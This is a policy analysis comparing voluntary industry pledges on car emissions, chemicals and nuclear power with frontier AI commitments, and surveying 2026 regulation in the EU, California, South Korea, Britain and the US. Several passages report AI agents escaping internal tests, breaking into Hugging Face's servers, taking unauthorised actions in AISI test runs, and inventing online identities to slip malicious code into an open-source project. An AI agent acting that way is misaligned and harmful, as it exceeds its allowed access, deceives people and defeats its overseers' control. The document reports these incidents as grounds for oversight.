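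ICCT blames the lack of any binding way to share the burden among carmakers. The carmakers' associations had made the promise for all their members together, so a company that kept selling heavy cars that used a lot of fuel had not broken any promise of its own. This problem hardly arises with the AI commitments, because each company made its own.

By 2006 it was clear that the European makers would miss the target. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) followed in April 2009. It required new cars to average 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and set each manufacturer a separate target based on the weight of its cars. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's target and result each year, so public findings on compliance became routine.

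The regulation also fined manufacturers that missed their targets. Through 2018, they owed €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars in 2016 at an average of 5 grams over its target would have owed €235 per car, or €235 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same excess would have cost €475 million.

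The 1998 promise is the best precedent for the view that governments need not punish a broken voluntary promise. European officials used the failure as the reason for a law, but its charges applied only to cars registered from 2012, so nobody had to pay for missing the promise. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that recognition of the failure inspired the binding targets.

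The prospect of that law may have done more than the promise had. The European makers' average fell by about 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by almost 5 grams a year over the next three years. Transport & Environment reports that car makers introduced fuel-saving models partly in reaction to the coming regulation, but it also mentions record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars. The recession makes the figures harder still to interpret, so the faster fall cannot be attributed to the regulation alone.

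The cases suggest that a voluntary promise works best when outsiders can measure whether companies keep it and companies believe that a government will act if they do not. Nuclear operators faced both conditions. Data on chemical companies' emissions were public, but the industry association did not penalize companies for ignoring its codes. Car makers' progress was always measured, and they improved fastest once a law was on its way.

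### A believable threat of law in Britain

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended something close to this condition in May 2024. It accepted the government's approach of leaving AI to existing regulators, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate. According to *Governing the ungovernable*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the condition for legislating was that the current approach appeared insufficient. The committee also wanted the government to publish its analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, so that Parliament could see whether they needed new ones.

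The committee was willing to wait on legislation, but in the same report it asked ministers to name developers that withheld models from AISI. Ministers would hold off on a law while saying publicly which promises companies were missing, and those findings would show whether a law was needed. Defenders of restraint tend to treat delaying a law and naming companies as conflicting choices.

The recommendation's weakness was that, unlike the car makers' agreement, it set no figure. Anyone could compare 152.3 with 140, but ministers would decide whether the existing framework was "insufficient". They could keep calling it adequate, and critics had no agreed measure to prove them wrong.

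The threat of law was most believable in the months before delays to the bill began in early 2025, and no original Seoul signatory is known to have published its first safety framework in the rest of that year. That is consistent with the threat having prompted companies to publish, although a company that already meant to publish would naturally have done so near the deadline whatever ministers said about a bill.

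Google's apparent cooperation with AISI over Gemini 3 fits less well, because by then a British law looked further off. Google's critics in Parliament and the press, acting as the informed outsiders that King and Lenox describe, probably influenced the company more than the prospect of a law did.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The chemical industry ran Responsible Care itself to protect its reputation. No government had obtained the promise, so the study doesn't directly show what happens when officials overlook a shortfall. It does show that companies can join a scheme that has no penalties and carry on much as before, which is relevant to AI but is only one case from one industry.

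Carbon dioxide from a car is easy to measure, and a gram means the same for every manufacturer. AI developers promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk, and these can differ considerably between companies. Regulators could count late reports, but a law that copied the car regulation too closely would reward companies for reporting on time even if their reports were poor.

King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required American factories to report their releases, and they warn that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Wang and colleagues had only what AI companies chose to publish.

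The nuclear comparison fits better in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and a serious accident at one would hurt them all. But American nuclear operators competed little with one another, while AI developers race to release models first. The United States, Britain and South Korea also had no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up the voluntary commitments.

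The car case also moved slowly. The regulation came eleven years after ACEA's promise, and another three years passed before a manufacturer could owe a penalty. Car makers plan their models years ahead and can use that time to redesign them. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about two and a half years, so a government that waited as long as the Commission did would be writing rules for products long gone from the market.

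## What governments have done where they hold binding powers

If governments overlooked broken promises because they had no legal power over AI companies, then governments that do have such power should be using it. Several acquired it in 2026, which allows a rough test, though most of them are not the governments that obtained the promises. Of the three that did, only South Korea has a national law on the most powerful models. Some American states have passed their own laws, and Britain is still deciding whether to pass one.

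| Law | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, test with outside experts, monitor models after release, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
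| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |

The EU could fine a developer with annual sales of €20 billion up to €600 million. The same company would owe California at most $1 million per violation, and South Korea's maximum penalty is less than one of the company's engineers earns in a year.

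### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models had a year to adapt to their duties under the AI Act before the European Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it in Europe and fine the developer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) gives 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* and says that more than 30 companies received questions on safety, security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that the office had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models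 and how they monitored models already on the market. British MPs had spent two years seeking much the same information from their own ministers.

Virkkunen made those remarks in Lisbon in November, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had replied. By then the office had moved on to the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and how many had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

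The dates of these questions are somewhat unclear. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews, suggests that the office had asked about the break-ins by mid-October, after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough. Ministers in London, by contrast, had treated voluntary cooperation as sufficient.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

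Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests inside the companies. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. This may be easier with OpenAI, because one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already public. If the companies successfully argue that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, the largest fines in the table will not apply to the incidents that alarmed governments most.

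European officials with a legal mandate asked companies direct questions almost immediately and said publicly that they had done so. A request for information is not a sanction, but four months is too short a time to judge a regulator by its fines. The officials also seem willing to continue, although Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

The Act would not have covered every shortfall. It requires developers to give their safety documentation to the AI Office, not to publish it, so a late model card like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not necessarily break the law. But the AI Office could have asked Google who had tested the model and when.

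### California

SB 53 is much closer to the voluntary promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. They must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it, a deadline missing from the White House and Seoul texts. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough for the law to cover, Google could not have used the lack of a deadline as a defence.

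xAI, which had been slow to finish its framework, last updated it two days before SB 53 took effect. The law may have prompted the update.

But the state's biggest case against a developer relies on older law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges the company's poorly secured testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. He wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation, which may be one reason to prefer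 the older law.

Part of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He says it assured the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out. Such a claim would have suited the FTC better than one about a late model card. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That reply doesn't answer the allegation about OpenAI's own statements, though it may be true of the agents' behaviour.

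California also has more to lose than almost any other government. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, and that half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. If fear of losing investment kept officials quiet, California should have been less willing to act than Britain.

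Bonta could have used the Unfair Competition Law at any time since the companies made their promises in 2023, but he sued only after AI agents broke into another company's servers, in what he described as one of 80 known incidents. Legal power alone had not been enough to produce a case, even after SB 53 added to it.

Proposals for much stronger law came in the same week as Bonta's lawsuit. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked four outside experts to advise on updating the state's rules, and the resulting recommendations would replace much of the discretion that the White House Accord leaves to companies. Each developer chooses and hires its own auditor under the Accord, whereas California would license auditors and might assign them to companies. A member of METR's staff had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters'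 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, while auditors under the Accord report to the company's board.

Other proposals would:

- cut the time a company has to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours
- let the state cap the use of AI to develop new AI
- let officials order a company to shut a model down at once if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with a court reviewing the order afterwards.

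Newsom had already signed two related bills in September: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification bodies, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The November recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts, and California cannot yet order an emergency shutdown of an AI model (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Newsom, who may run for president, also has a political interest in the contrast with Trump.

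### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier models, but neither has taken effect. Neither state therefore has an enforcement record that could support or weaken any explanation of why sanctions have been rare.

South Korea is the only one of the three original governments with a binding national law on powerful models, but its AI Basic Act is a poor test of how governments use binding powers. The fine is only 30 million won, so if the ministry in Seoul never fined Samsung, nobody could tell whether it was protecting a national champion or had decided that the sum was too small to pursue. The law also does not make the Seoul commitments binding. Samsung failed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, almost a year before the law took effect, and the law's duties apply only to models trained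 with very large amounts of computing power.

### Britain: conditions without a trigger

In the second half of 2026, British ministers moved towards powers that they had seen no need for in February. On 8 July Kanishka Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but pointed out that AISI already saw the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) also reports that later that month AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents' hacking ability, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to win over the person who had to approve it. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards for the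 tests, so ordinary customers would be less likely to see such behaviour.

In August Narayan said that binding rules could follow if the voluntary arrangements stopped giving adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He did not say how anyone would tell when they had. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 in September, without giving it to AISI, looked like a possible example, but ministers lobbied Washington for access rather than announcing a law to secure it.

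In July, MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattack. The amendment would have let ministers close data centres in an emergency caused by AI, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports. Members of the House of Lords proposed similar powers. Mondaq (2026) reports that the government rejected the idea, and that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" because other countries could still develop or misuse the systems. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a kill switch, but a weak one to setting conditions for models on sale in Britain.

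In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action. The committee complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers can pass liability on to businesses that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

### The October clause

On 12 October Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed, not to the company that built it.

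A week later the government tabled a new clause for the cyber bill, so Polo's criticism does not strictly apply to it. People disagree about how far the clause answers her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refused. A foreign developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. On this reading, ministers would gain many of the powers AISI lacks.

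Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, reads the clause much more narrowly in *Cyber security* and thinks it is too weak. In his account, it lets the government gather information after an incident in which people lost "oversight or control" of an agent, but companies would report near misses only if they chose to. Dame Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name an incident that the clause would cover, and he could not promise more than a possible answer by letter.

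The government's own description is closer to Miller's. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation after a consultation with industry. The two readings may be compatible, since a clause about incidents can include strong powers to investigate them. MPs debated the bill in late November, after the Lords had added the clause. Developers will not know exactly what they must do until ministers write the secondary legislation, and a clause about security incidents would be poorly suited to dealing with a model card published late or a company that withheld a model from AISI.

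Smith argues against the clause on the grounds that friction of this kind already limits Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. European law may well explain the difference. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so regulation aimed at AI developers cannot be the main cause of its 7%.

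### "Guardrails for growth"

The fullest British proposal came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of backbench MPs chaired by Liam Byrne, which published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee had complained in September that AISI was slow to meet it. Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praise AISI but point out that a company cooperating by choice can stop sending it unreleased models, keep incidents to itself, or ignore the institute in a dispute over a model's safety.

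Ministers had said least about such disputes. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that each company applies its own threshold and judges its own systems against it.

The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory right to examine a model and of any power to restrict or halt its release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable.

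This goes well beyond what MPs asked for in 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted ministers to name uncooperative developers and be ready to legislate. The new report also responds to the argument that regulation slows growth. Drawing on OECD estimates, it says that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that businesses and the public will not adopt systems they do not trust. It is hard to show in advance whether a regulator would create that trust, and developers could still delay their British releases.

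The committee concedes that jurisdiction is a harder problem, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside Britain. A British regulator could block a sale in Britain, but it would struggle to pause a training run in California, even if the statute gave it that power.

Twelve days after the report, Andy Burnham backed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, an international agreement that he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. According to 10 Downing Street, one of its four principles is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The companies had already promised versions of this in 2023 and 2024.

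### The blocked Senate bill

The United States came closest to a federal law on September 24, when Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it includes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the law treated a late safety report as a violation, a company that published three weeks late could owe $5.25 million, five times California's maximum for a single violation.

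Five days later, one senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews, apparently this one. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a vote if no senator objects, and sponsors sometimes request this to move quickly or to make opponents object in public. Because a single objection ends the attempt, it is very weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill, and no evidence of whether companies had kept their promises.

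Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on the same day. That voluntary agreement set the companies' later deadlines for hiring auditors and forming committees. Newsom presented California's plans as a response to the lack of federal rules. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further than Schatz and Warner by proposing a ban on developing superintelligence and a moratorium until the country has safety regulations.

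Despite the objection, the sponsors of the Schatz and Warner bill can still take it through a committee. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators' votes to end debate before a final vote, and the president, who had just praised the companies' "self-policing", could veto it if it passed.
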